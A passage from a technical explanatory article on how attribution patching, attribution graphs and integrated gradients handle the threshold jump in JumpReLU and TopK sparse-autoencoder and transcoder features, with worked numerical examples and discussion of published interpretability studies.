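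An edge score passes through one jump, that of the later feature. Its backward pass starts at $f_d$, inside the SAE, and can leave only through the activation rule and the encoder. The pass-through gradient cannot remove $s_d$ because it only lets a gradient skip an SAE on its way from $x'$ to $x$. The stop-gradients block the routes through SAEs in between, and the change in $u$ comes from two forward passes, so neither adds a jump.

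Edges into error nodes need an additional step because an error node is a vector, and computing its derivative entry by entry would take one backward pass per entry. Marks and colleagues instead take the dot product of the error and its gradient $\partial m/\partial d$, treated as a constant, and differentiate the resulting single number. This takes two backward passes in total.

The activation rule also affects these edges. The derivative of $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$ with respect to $x$ is $I - J$, and $J$ contains only the active features. The edge into the error node therefore includes any linear effect that an inactive feature would have contributed to $J$.

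### A feature with no incoming edges

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plural feature $d$ has a threshold of 1 and a pre-activation of 0.8 on "The teacher", so it is off. An earlier feature $u$ has activation 0 on "The teacher" and 5 on "The teachers", and each unit of $u$ raises $d$'s pre-activation by 0.64. Patching $u$ to 5 raises $d$'s pre-activation to 0.8 + 0.64 × 5 = 4, so $d$ switches on with an activation of 4. With the gradient of 0.3 from before, and assuming the later layers respond linearly, the true effect of the edge is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. The edge score is 0.3 × 0 × 0.64 × 5 = 0, because the slope of $d$'s activation is 0 while $d$ is off.

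In this example $u$ causes the whole change in $d$, and $d$ has a node score of 1.2, yet the edge between them scores zero. Every other edge into $d$ on this prompt, from a feature or an error node, also scores zero because its score contains the same factor $s_d = 0$, so lowering the edge threshold does not recover these edges.

With a ReLU, the same pre-activations would give the right answer. The feature would already be on at 0.8, so the true change would be 3.2 and the true effect 0.96, which equals the edge score of 0.3 × 1 × 0.64 × 5. But if the clean pre-activation were −0.2, ReLU would also give an edge score of zero, even though $u$ would raise the activation to 3. So the circuits for Pythia-70M, whose SAEs use ReLU, can have missing edges too. JumpReLU adds to the problem by switching off features with small positive pre-activations, which would have had incoming edges under ReLU,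 and by making each missed entry larger.

The scores of a later JumpReLU feature depend on its state on the two prompts.

| Clean prompt | Patch prompt | Node score | Scores of incoming edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |
| Off | On | Can be large | 0 |
| On | Off | Can be large | Can be nonzero, but usually the wrong size |
| On | On | In proportion to the change in activation | Can be nonzero, with no error from the jump if the feature stays on |

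An edge can be missing even for a feature $d$ that is off on both prompts. One earlier feature might push $d$ over its threshold while another keeps it below, and each then has an effect that would appear if the researcher patched it alone. With a TopK SAE, an earlier feature can also switch $d$ on or off by changing a competitor's pre-activation, and the derivative omits this effect whether $d$ is on or off.

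In the graph, $d$ would appear to affect the output but have no cause. Its outgoing edges can still be correct, because they use the measured change in $d$ from 0 to 4. But an outgoing edge also scores zero if it leads to another feature that is off on the clean prompt. If a plural noun switches on one feature, which switches on a second, which switches on a third, all three can have large node scores with no edges between them.

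Features of this kind are common in subject-verb agreement. In Gemma-2-2B, Marks and colleagues found features that stay on throughout a noun phrase whose main noun is plural, except on singular phrases nested inside it. When the clean prompt has a singular subject and the patch prompt has a plural one, such a feature would normally be off in the clean run, so its incoming edges would score zero at every token.

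Swapping the prompts recovers some of the effect. If "The teachers" is the clean prompt, $d$ is on with a pre-activation of 4, and removing $u$ lowers it to 0.8. The edge score is 0.3 × 0.64 × (−5) = −0.96, while the true effect is −1.2 because $d$ switches off. Marks and colleagues count the patch prompt's verb as positive in their metric, which would make these values +0.96 and +1.2. If half the prompt pairs ran in each direction, the edge score would average 0.48 and the true effect would average 1.2. The edge would then probably pass the threshold, but with less than half its true weight.

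### Scores on a single prompt

Marks and colleagues use zero ablation when there is only one prompt. With this method, a feature that is already off has a score of zero, so it doesn't enter the graph. A feature therefore can't have a large node score while its activation rule sets all its incoming edges to zero. They use zero ablation for a classifier that predicts professions from biographies and for behaviours they discover automatically by clustering.

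Zero ablation misses a different case, in which an earlier feature holds a later one below its threshold and removing the earlier one would switch the later one on. The later feature is off on the prompt, so its node score is zero, and the graph contains neither the feature nor the suppression. Edges between active features also remain inexact, because the gradient misestimates the change when removing the earlier feature switches the later one off.

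Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, use scores of this kind on Google's Gemma-1 2B. In-context learning is a model's ability to infer a task, such as giving a word's opposite, from examples in its prompt. They trained gated SAEs on the residual stream and attention outputs, and transcoders for the MLPs, then converted all of them to JumpReLU. They grouped tokens by role, such as the input word, the arrow that follows it, and the output word. Each node in their graph is a feature paired with one of these roles.

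To score nodes, they run the model forwards and backwards without SAEs, then apply the SAEs to the stored activation vectors. A feature's score is its activation times $g \cdot v_i$, summed over tokens with the same role. This avoids the jump in the same way as the method with pass-through gradients. To score edges, they take the highest-scoring features for each layer and token role as targets and compute gradients from each target back to features up to one layer away. Every target is active somewhere in the prompts, since its score would otherwise be zero, so its incoming edges can be nonzero. However, an edge that acts by switching the target on or off still has the wrong weight.

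### Evidence from JumpReLU SAEs

The circuits for Gemma-2-2B are the main evidence that the original method works with JumpReLU. Marks and colleagues used Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 features each for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of all 26 layers. They measured a circuit's faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when every node outside the circuit is set to its average value. For agreement across a relative clause, a circuit of 223 nodes in Gemma-2-2B had a faithfulness of 0.21, while a circuit in Pythia-70M reached the same faithfulness with 86 nodes.

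This measure depends only on which nodes are in the circuit, with or without error nodes, so deleting every edge would leave it unchanged. Kharlapenko and colleagues also compute faithfulness by removing nodes, and note that, like Marks and colleagues, they do not fully ablate edges. A circuit on JumpReLU SAEs can therefore have good faithfulness and still be missing many edges.

Marks and colleagues also compared estimated and exact effects. On 30 prompts with relative clauses, they patched individual features and error nodes and plotted the exact effects against the estimates for each layer. Their finding that attribution patching is accurate outside the earliest layers comes from this comparison, which does not include edges.

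This result most likely comes only from ReLU SAEs on Pythia-70M, although the paper does not limit it to one model and its wording could also cover JumpReLU SAEs. The plots stop at layer 6, roughly where Pythia-70M ends and far short of Gemma-2-2B's last layer. An earlier preprint by Marks and colleagues, which has circuits only for Pythia-70M, reports the same finding in almost the same words. The case for accurate node scores on Gemma Scope therefore rests on the argument that these scores do not cross the jump and on the faithfulness of the resulting circuits.

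Kharlapenko and colleagues checked node scores on JumpReLU SAEs, with worse results. They disabled individual nodes and computed the correlation between the actual and estimated effects. The correlation was fairly low before layer 6 of the model's 18 layers, and for the attention SAEs and transcoders it became adequate only in the last third. They suggest that the cause may be the quality of their SAEs, the difficulty of the task or the grouping of tokens, and they restricted their circuits to layers 10 to 17. The derivative of JumpReLU is not a plausible cause, because their node gradients never pass through it.

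The same study contains a test closer to measuring an edge. Kharlapenko and colleagues had found features that detect which task the examples demonstrate, and later features that carry out the task. For each task, they removed the direction of the strongest detection feature, kept the attention patterns fixed, and measured how far the activations of the execution features fell. The activations fell substantially for most tasks, though the link was unusually weak for naming a person's profession and for turning a verb into its "-ing" form. Because the test measures activations directly, it includes any jump when an execution feature switches off. But it averages only activations that were nonzero at the start, so it cannot detect a feature that switches on.

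## How do attribution graphs avoid the jump, and what do they leave out?

An attribution graph is a diagram of how the features active on one prompt contribute to each other and to the model's next token. Each edge into a feature measures a contribution to the feature's pre-activation rather than its activation. The pre-activation doesn't jump at the threshold, so computing the edges doesn't require the derivative of the activation function. The tradeoff is that the graph leaves out features that are inactive on that prompt.

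### Replacing the MLP layers

When an MLP lies between two SAE features, the effect of one on the other passes through the MLP's nonlinearity, so the matrix $P$ in the edge formula of Marks and colleagues varies from prompt to prompt and is accurate only for small changes. A transcoder avoids this because its features can stand in for the MLP. It has the same parts as an SAE, but it learns to produce an MLP's output from that MLP's input.

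*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, developed attribution graphs with a variant called the cross-layer transcoder, which uses JumpReLU. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, with a separate direction for each. One feature can therefore replace a chain of near-copies in successive layers. On an analogy prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder.

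Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. When this transcoder replaced the MLPs, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest ones. This replacement is too inaccurate for explaining the original model, so they build a local replacement model for each prompt. It adds back the transcoder's error at each MLP output. It also freezes the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values on the prompt. The attention patterns set how much each token takes from earlier tokens, and the model divides its activation vectors by the denominators to rescale them. On that prompt, all the local replacement model's activations and outputs match the original's exactly.

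### Edges that end before the activation rule

The activation rules are the only nonlinearities left in the local replacement model. For an earlier feature $u$ and a later feature $d$, the edge is

$$A_{u \to d} = f_u \sum_{\ell} w_d \cdot P_\ell \, v_u^{\ell}$$

Here $f_u$ is the activation of $u$, and $w_d$ is the encoder row of $d$. The layer $\ell$ runs from $u$'s layer to the one before $d$'s. The vector $v_u^{\ell}$ is the direction $u$ writes into the MLP output at layer $\ell$, and the matrix $P_\ell$ carries a vector from there to $d$'s input. Stop-gradients block every route through another MLP, so $P_\ell$ includes only paths through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.

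The sum is the change in $d$'s pre-activation per unit of $u$. Marks and colleagues multiply the corresponding quantity by the slope $s_d$, which the attribution graph omits. The omission makes no difference for active features, whose slope is 1. The formula would still give nonzero edges for inactive features, but they are not nodes in the graph. The activation rule therefore matters only in the forward pass, where it determines which features are nodes and how large each $f_u$ is.

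Because everything between the nodes is linear, the edges into $d$ add up exactly to its pre-activation:

$$z_d = \sum_u A_{u \to d}$$

The sum includes earlier active features, the error nodes, and the token embeddings (the model's starting vector for each token). Any transcoder offsets add a constant. Each edge is thus the amount by which $d$'s pre-activation would fall if $u$ were removed and every other node stayed the same. It is an exact contribution to that pre-activation on a single prompt, whereas an edge score from Marks and colleagues estimates the effect of moving from one prompt to another.

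The exactness depends on freezing attention, so the graph doesn't show why the model attended to a particular token, which is sometimes the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" token but omits the step in which the model finds that token because it followed "Aunt".

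### The backward pass in current software

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes how the open-source library circuit-tracer computes the edges of an attribution graph. The library puts stop-gradients on the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators and the feature activations. For each target feature $d$, it starts a backward pass at the MLP input that $d$ reads, using the encoder row $w_d$ as the gradient. The edge from an earlier node to $d$ is the dot product of the gradient at that node's output and the vector the node writes. One backward pass gives all the edges into $d$. For an output token, the starting vector is the direction that raises the token's score, minus the average of these directions over the vocabulary.

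The backward pass starts on the input side of the activation function, so the method is the same for every activation function. The transcoders in this study, for the Qwen3 models, use ReLU. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present a library that trains cross-layer transcoders with JumpReLU and passes them to circuit-tracer for attribution. They freeze the nonlinearities with a stop-gradient and describe no backward rule specific to JumpReLU. The method doesn't need one because the gradient never reaches the function.

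Ameisen and colleagues note that the straight-through estimator used in training gives nonzero gradients to some inactive features, which complicates a possible speed-up that would compute only with the active ones. The estimator is not used to compute the edges of an attribution graph.

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, apply the method to Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images as well as text, using TopK transcoders that keep 48 features per token. They list stop-gradients on the normalisation, the attention patterns and the ReLU, but do not mention the TopK selection. This does not affect the edges, because a gradient that starts at a pre-activation does not pass through the selection. It does affect how to interpret them, because the edges into a feature account for its pre-activation but not for the cutoff, which depends on the other features'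 pre-activations. If a feature is on at 2.0 and its nearest competitor is off at 1.9, the graph explains the 2.0 but does not include the competitor.

### An exact sum can still give a wrong prediction

On "The teachers", the plural feature $d$ from the earlier example has a pre-activation of 4 and a threshold of 1, and the edge from the earlier feature $u$ is 0.64 × 5 = 3.2. In the table, a token embedding, an error node and a feature $q$ that inhibits $d$ together contribute the remaining 0.8. The numbers are invented, and in each row one node is removed while the others stay fixed.

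| Node removed | Edge into $d$ | Pre-activation of $d$ afterwards | True change in $d$'s activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature $u$ | 3.2 | 0.8 | −4.0 |
| Token embedding | 0.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Error node | 0.6 | 3.4 | −0.6 |
| Feature $q$ | −0.3 | 4.3 | +0.3 |

The edges sum to 4, and each gives the correct change in pre-activation. Three also give the correct change in activation, but the edge from $u$ does not, because removing $u$ switches $d$ off. For a JumpReLU feature, an edge correctly predicts the effect of removing its source as long as the edge is smaller than the target's margin above its threshold, here 4 − 1 = 3.

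The discrepancy is worse when a feature needs several sources to stay on. Suppose two features each contribute 0.8 to a target with a threshold of 1, and nothing else contributes. The target's activation is 1.6. Removing either source turns it off, a change of −1.6, but each edge is only 0.8. No split of the 1.6 between the two sources could match both effects, so this is a limit of additive attribution, not an error in the edges.

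### Features that are off

A model's output can depend on a feature being inactive because something suppressed it. Ameisen and colleagues found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model that has features promoting declining to answer a question. Features for familiar people and for questions with known answers suppress these "can't answer" features. So when the model gives a confident answer about Michael Jordan, part of the explanation is that the "can't answer" features are off.

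In an example with invented numbers, the wording of a question adds 3 to the pre-activation of a "can't answer" feature, a feature for a famous person subtracts 4, and the threshold is 1. The pre-activation is −1, so the "can't answer" feature is off. Removing the famous-person feature would raise the pre-activation to 3 and switch the "can't answer" feature on. But the graph, like a sparse feature circuit scored by zero ablation, omits both the "can't answer" feature and the −4 edge into it.

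Attribution graphs leave out inactive features because of how the nodes are chosen, not because of the formula. An edge into an inactive feature is as easy to compute as any other, and the edges into it add up to its pre-activation, so they would show how far below the threshold it is and why. Ameisen and colleagues say that researchers can add particular inactive features they already suspect are relevant. But this gives up much of the method's appeal, which is that it needs no hypothesis in advance. Adding all the inactive features is impractical because each new target needs its own backward pass, and in the 10-million-feature transcoder more than 100,000 features are off for each one that is on.

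For the "can't answer" case, they compared pairs of prompts that differed in whether the person was known, such as Michael Jordan and the made-up Michael Batkin, and examined the features active on at least one prompt of each pair. This reveals features that are off on one prompt but on for the other. It works only if the researcher can think of a suitable second prompt. As a possible unsupervised method, they suggest ablating features one at a time and collecting the inactive features that a single ablation would switch on.

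Hanna and Ameisen tested whether Qwen3 models choose "an" over "a" because they have already planned the next word, as in "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant". On successful prompts, the graphs contained features for the planned word. Far fewer of these features were active when the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters failed to write "an" than when they succeeded. A graph of one such failure would show what produced the wrong article, but the missing planning features became apparent only when Hanna and Ameisen compared failures with successes.

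### Weights that do not depend on the prompt

Earlier work on transcoders aimed for something more general than a graph of one prompt. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, gives the example of a Polish-surname feature that activates a later feature on one input. Patching on that input does not show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames sometimes fail to. With SAEs on either side of an MLP, the gradient between the two features depends on the input, so it has the same limitation.

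With transcoders, the contribution of $u$ to $d$ at the same token is the product of $f_u$ and $v_u \cdot w_d$. The activation $f_u$ depends on the input, but $v_u \cdot w_d$ depends only on the transcoders' weights. Attention and normalisation add input-dependent factors. Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much they could learn this way by interpreting features without reading the text that activated them. From the weights and from circuits on anonymised prompts, they concluded that one feature in GPT-2 Small responded to semicolons in parenthetical citations, and the examples that activated the feature most strongly confirmed this.

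Their derivation ignores the ReLU by assuming that the later feature is active. The fixed weight therefore describes an effect on the pre-activation. Under the activation rule, the resulting change in activation also depends on the feature's other inputs. With the earlier weight of 0.64, $u$ adds 3.2 to $d$'s pre-activation. If $d$ starts at −3, it reaches 0.2 and stays off. If it starts at 0.8, it switches on and its activation rises by 4. If it starts at 2, it is already on and its activation rises by 3.2.

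Many large weights have no effect on any realistic input, which Ameisen and colleagues call interference. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so nearly every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. The researchers checked the connections of 1,000 features from graphs of addition problems on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share connected features that were never active on the same token.

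To remove these connections, they multiply each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

$$V_{ud} \, \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_u f_d]}{\mathbb{E}[f_d]}$$

where $V_{ud}$ is the fixed weight between the features, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large sample of text. This ranks the interpretable connections higher, but it treats suppression badly. If $u$ always turns $d$ off, then $f_u f_d$ is zero on every token, and the score is zero however negative the weight. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and regard it as the global equivalent of the missing inactive features in a graph.

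### Testing graphs by perturbation

A graph describes the local replacement model, so its edges are hypotheses about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues test them by changing features in the original model and measuring the effect on later features and the output. Their method, constrained patching, computes the altered MLP outputs once, holds them fixed over a chosen range of layers, and runs the model onwards from the end of that range. Attention patterns keep their original values.

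With attention frozen, such a test can hardly contradict a direct edge, because the edge and the intervention use the same fixed weights. A change in $u$ therefore has nearly the predicted effect on $d$'s pre-activation by construction. Ameisen and colleagues point this out, and say that the experiments really test the knock-on effects, such as whether the change in $d$ affects a third feature and the output.

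In their case studies, the researchers usually set groups of related features to the opposite of their original values, because setting them to zero often changed the output too little. On the prompt "36+59=", reversing the features for a final digit of 6 made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 98 instead of 95. The features for the approximate size of the sum changed little, as the graph implied. The wrong answer ends in 8, as does 9 + 9. The same reasoning would suggest that reversing the features for 9 gives 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

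Interventions of this size provide little evidence about whether the active set stays fixed. In the plural example, reversing $u$ from 5 to −5 lowers $d$'s pre-activation by 6.4, so $d$ switches off. Its activation falls by 4, while linear arithmetic predicts a fall of 6.4. If we check only whether the activation fell, we would count the prediction as correct.

Ameisen and colleagues ran a broader test on every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. To score each feature's influence on a later one, they took the absolute values of the edges, scaled the edges into each node to sum to 1, and added up the products along every path between the two features. They then ablated the earlier feature and measured the change in the later one's activation as a fraction of its original value. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, averaged 0.72 between the influence scores and the measured changes.

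That is good evidence that the graphs identify which active features influence which others, but it is weaker evidence about the jump. A feature that was off has no original activation to divide by, so the test cannot count features that switch on. It does count features that switch off, but a rank correlation is not very sensitive to whether a feature lost 3.2 or 4. Influence scores are also unsigned, so the test does not check whether a connection excites or suppresses.

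Ameisen and colleagues also tested the local replacement model as a whole by perturbing both it and the original model at one token, then comparing the resulting changes in their internal activations layer by layer. One layer after the perturbation, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the error is relative to the squared size of the original model's change, a cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least about 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the discrepancy at that point would be in the direction of the change, not its size.

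Agreement became much worse over further layers, especially in size, and larger transcoders did worse than smaller ones. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the frozen normalisation is the cause, because the original model rescales its activation vectors after a perturbation and the replacement model does not. In this comparison, the replacement model reapplied its activation rules after the perturbation, so features could switch on. The figures therefore measure a more flexible model than the graph, whose set of features stays the same under any intervention.

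Hanna and Ameisen measured how much of an intervention's effect depends on later features responding. They set the planning features to zero where a model had correctly written "an", and to five times their usual activation where it had failed to. Zeroing them made "an" less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely. When they repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, zeroing reduced the probability of "an" by less, and boosting lowered it as often as it raised it. Most of the effect therefore came through changes in other features. Some of those features were presumably already active and had edges in the graph, and others may have switched on, but the experiment does not separate the two.

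## Can averaging gradients along a path recover the jump?

Averaging gradients along a path recovers only part of the change when a feature switches on. Integrated gradients, the standard method of this kind, includes the rise in activation above the threshold but leaves out the jump at the threshold. Averaging over more points doesn't help, because the gradient doesn't increase at any of them to account for the jump.

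### Attributions that add up

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to explain a network's prediction by its inputs, such as the pixels of an image. They wanted to fix a weakness of single gradients, which they illustrated with the function $1 - \max(1-x, 0)$. This function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$ the output changes by 1, but the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, so multiplying it by the change in $x$ gives zero. The average gradient over the whole path is 0.5, because the gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second. Multiplying this average by the change of 2 in $x$ gives 1, which matches the change in output.

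For a metric $m$ that depends on several components $a_1, a_2, \ldots$, such as the feature activations of one SAE, the score of component $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i = (a_{i,\text{patch}} - a_{i,\text{clean}}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}\big(a_{\text{clean}} + t\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})\big)\, dt$$

Here $a$ without an index is the list of all the components, and $t$ is the fraction of the way from the clean values to the patch values. All components move together along a straight line. Attribution patching uses the same formula, but with the gradient at $t = 0$ instead of the average gradient.

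The scores have a property called completeness, which means that they sum to the total change in the metric:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = m(a_{\text{patch}}) - m(a_{\text{clean}})$$

Completeness lets a researcher read the scores as shares of a total. Sundararajan and colleagues studied a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. For one molecule, they reported that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46 percent of the network's output and all other pairs contributed −3 percent. These percentages would have no clear meaning if the scores did not add up to the output.

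### The fundamental theorem with jumps

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Along the path, the metric is a function $M(t)$ of $t$ alone. By the chain rule, $M'(t)$ is the sum, over all components, of each component's gradient times its total change. Integrating $M'(t)$ from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the scores, which therefore equals $M(1) - M(0)$. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) uses the same argument for curved paths.

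The theorem in this form needs $M$ to be continuous. If $M$ jumps at points $t_1, t_2, \ldots$ and is smooth in between, we can apply the theorem to each smooth stretch and add the results. The changes at the jumps remain:

$$M(1) - M(0) = \int_0^1 M'(t)\,dt + \sum_j \big[M(t_j^+) - M(t_j^-)\big]$$

where $M(t_j^-)$ and $M(t_j^+)$ are the values just before and just after the jump. Integrated gradients compute only the integral.

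Sundararajan and colleagues' completeness proposition requires a function that is "differentiable almost everywhere", which a footnote defines to include being continuous everywhere. Networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling qualify, but JumpReLU and TopK do not. This is easy to overlook because JumpReLU is differentiable almost everywhere in the ordinary sense, failing at only one point. The definition of a path method that Lundstrom and colleagues use requires only that derivatives exist almost everywhere, so the formula still gives a finite and plausible number for JumpReLU, but that number need not equal the change in the function's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, also describes completeness and its companion axioms as meant for differentiable models.

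For a JumpReLU feature whose pre-activation rises from $a$ below the threshold $\theta$ to $b$ above it, the derivative is 1 only between $\theta$ and $b$. Integrating it gives $b - \theta$, but the activation changes by $b$. The missing $\theta$ is the weight of the spike in the generalised derivative. JumpReLU is also the sum of a shifted ReLU and a step of height $\theta$. Integrated gradients are linear, so the score for JumpReLU is the sum of the scores for these two parts. The score is exact for the shifted ReLU, which is continuous, and zero for the step. On a step function, the method therefore violates the axiom that motivated it, which requires a nonzero score for an input if changing that input alone changes the output.

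The table compares a single gradient, taken at the starting value, with integrated gradients for a feature with a threshold of 1.

| Change in pre-activation | True change in activation | Single gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | +1.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1.1 | +1.1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| 1.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 to 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

Integrated gradients are wrong by exactly 1, the threshold, in every row. They are more accurate than the single gradient when a feature switches on. When a feature switches off, the single gradient is usually closer because it happens to count some of the jump, and integrated gradients are closer only if the pre-activation falls below $-\theta$. Swapping the clean and patch values only changes the sign of the integrated gradients, so their error is the same size in both directions, unlike that of attribution patching.

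### The calculation with ten points

Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at a few points. Marks and colleagues use $N = 10$ points of the form $\alpha\, a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha)\, a_{\text{patch}}$, with $\alpha = 0, 0.1, \ldots, 0.9$, so the points include the patch value but not the clean value. Their printed formula sums the gradients without dividing by $N$, which must be a mistake because it would make the result ten times too large.

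Suppose we apply the corrected formula to a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 1, a clean pre-activation of 0.5 and a patch pre-activation of 1.5. The ten points are 1.5, 1.4, 1.3 and so on down to 0.6. The feature is on at the five points from 1.5 to 1.1, where its gradient is 1, and off at the other five, where its gradient is 0. The average gradient is 0.5 and the pre-activation changes by 1, so the estimate is 0.5, while the true change is 1.5.

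Half the points are also active with 100 points or a million, so the estimate stays at 0.5. The point at exactly 1.0 counts as off here. Counting it as on would raise the estimate to 0.6 with ten points and 0.51 with 100, but the estimate would still converge to 0.5 as the number of points grows.

Placing points very close to the threshold doesn't help either, because the gradient is 0 at 0.999 and 1 at 1.001, and it is never large. With ten points, one of the gradients would have to be larger by 10 to make up the missing 1.

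Unlike gradients, function values change sharply across the threshold. If we replace each gradient with the actual change in activation over one step of 0.1, the step from 1.0 to 1.1 contributes 1.1 and the four steps above it contribute 0.4, for the correct total of 1.5. But the intermediate values cancel, leaving only the activation at 1.5 minus the activation at 0.5. For a metric at the end of a language model, the same procedure amounts to activation patching, which needs a forward pass for each component.

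Sundararajan and colleagues recommend adding up the scores, comparing the sum with the actual change in output, and using more steps if the two disagree. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5 percent, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. This check would reveal a jump on the path, because the sum would converge to the wrong value and adding steps would eventually stop helping. The remaining difference is the net size of all the jumps on the path. It can be small even when individual jumps are large, if some raise the metric and others lower it.

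### The exchange about gated SAEs

In their 2024 paper on gated SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues warned that the discontinuity causes problems for methods such as integrated gradients "that discretely approximate a path integral", and named the circuits of Marks and colleagues as an application. In the paper's limitations section, they considered whether a more expressive SAE might overfit, since the language model itself contains no step functions. They saw no sign of overfitting overall, but noted that their evaluations did not test whether the features were causally meaningful variables in the model's computation.

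In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter questioned the warning, which they took to mean that the model's output is a discontinuous function of the feature activations. They argued that integrated gradients should still work well, because with enough intermediate points, some would lie close to the discontinuity on each side and the error would be small. They thought attribution patching would do badly, but not much worse than it already did with ReLU.

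Another participant, who had not worked through all the mathematics, replied that both methods break down because they use only derivatives, which carry no information about the jump. Integrated gradients can therefore give the same result for a ReLU and a JumpReLU, although activation patching would distinguish them. The first commenter agreed.

The jump formula supports the reply, provided the ReLU in the comparison is shifted to start at the threshold. It also shows that the paper's warning was right but gave a misleading reason. The phrase about discrete approximation wrongly suggests that an exact integral would be safe.

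The commenter also described the problem slightly inaccurately, in a way that matters for feature circuits. A language model's output is a continuous function of the feature activations, because the later layers contain no jumps. The jump occurs earlier, between a feature's pre-activation and its activation. Whether integrated gradients fail therefore depends on whether the path crosses that jump.

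### What averaging does repair

Marks and colleagues adopted integrated gradients because of curvature in the language model, not because of the SAEs. The nodes whose effects attribution patching underestimated were in the layer 0 MLP and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients were considerably more accurate.

A single gradient gives too small an effect when the metric is flatter at the clean value than along the rest of the path, as in the example from Sundararajan and colleagues. It gives too large an effect when the metric flattens along the way, as with the plural feature from "The teacher", where the estimate is 1.2 and the true effect is 1.0. Suppose the metric is $0.3a - 0.0125a^2$, where $a$ is the feature's activation. This has the right slope at 0 and the right value at 4. The slope falls from 0.3 to 0.2 along the path and averages 0.25, so the exact integral gives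 0.25 × 4 = 1.0. The ten points lie between 0.4 and 4, where the slope averages 0.245, so the formula gives 0.98. The only error here comes from the spacing, so more points would bring the result closer to 1.0.

This improvement takes more computation because integrated gradients, unlike attribution patching, need a separate set of runs whenever one node lies downstream of another. The extra computation grows with the number of points on the path and the depth of the model. Marks and colleagues say it was manageable because their models were small.

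Nodes that do not depend on each other, such as the features of one SAE at one token, can share their runs. If the runs move all of these features at once, completeness applies to the group, and a feature's score need not match the effect of patching it alone. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues compare two ways of dividing credit using the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with inputs that move from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole change of 1 to $x_1$, the smaller input throughout, although moving either input alone from (0, 0) would change nothing.

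### When the path of a node score meets a jump

The path for a node score starts after the feature's own activation rule, so it can cross a jump only in a later SAE. This can happen only if that SAE's error is kept from the clean run instead of recomputed.

The earlier feature $u$ and the plural feature $d$ illustrate the difference. Moving $u$ from 0 to 5 raises $d$'s pre-activation from 0.8 to 4, past its threshold of 1. Each unit increase in the output of $d$'s SAE raises the metric by 0.3. For simplicity, we assume the activation vector is a single number equal to $d$'s pre-activation, and $d$'s direction is 1.

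If the SAE recomputes its error, the later layers receive 0.8 at the start of the path and 4 at the end. The effect of $u$ is 0.3 × 3.2 = 0.96, and because the relationship is linear, a single gradient already gives this answer.

If the error stays fixed, it is 0.8 throughout, because $d$ is off on the clean prompt and the SAE reconstructs nothing. At the end of the path, $d$ contributes 4, so the later layers receive 4.8 and the effect is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. A single gradient gives 0. Integrated gradients give 0.3 × (4 − 1) = 0.9, because they include only the smooth rise in $d$ from 1 to 4 after it switches on at a $u$ of about 0.31. They miss the jump from 0 to 1, which accounts for the remaining 0.3 × 1 = 0.3.

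The second calculation also describes the edge from $u$ to $d$, which always passes through $d$'s activation rule. Averaging the gradients along the path of $u$, instead of taking them from the clean run as Marks and colleagues do for edges, would have raised this edge from 0 to 0.9, three quarters of its true value of 1.2. It would recover much less for a feature that only just switches on. The missing fraction is $\theta / b$, where $b$ is the final pre-activation, so it is a quarter when $b = 4$ but ten elevenths when $b = 1.1$. Averaging could therefore restore many of the missing edges, but edges that barely push a feature over its threshold would get the weakest scores relative to their true values. It would also repeat the backward pass from each target feature at every point on the path.

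### Adding the jumps back

One repair is to compute the second term of the jump formula and add it. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) does this for credit scoring. Lenders in the United States have to explain their decisions, and many scoring models use decision trees. A tree's output changes only where an input crosses a cutoff, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and ordinary integrated gradients cannot explain it.

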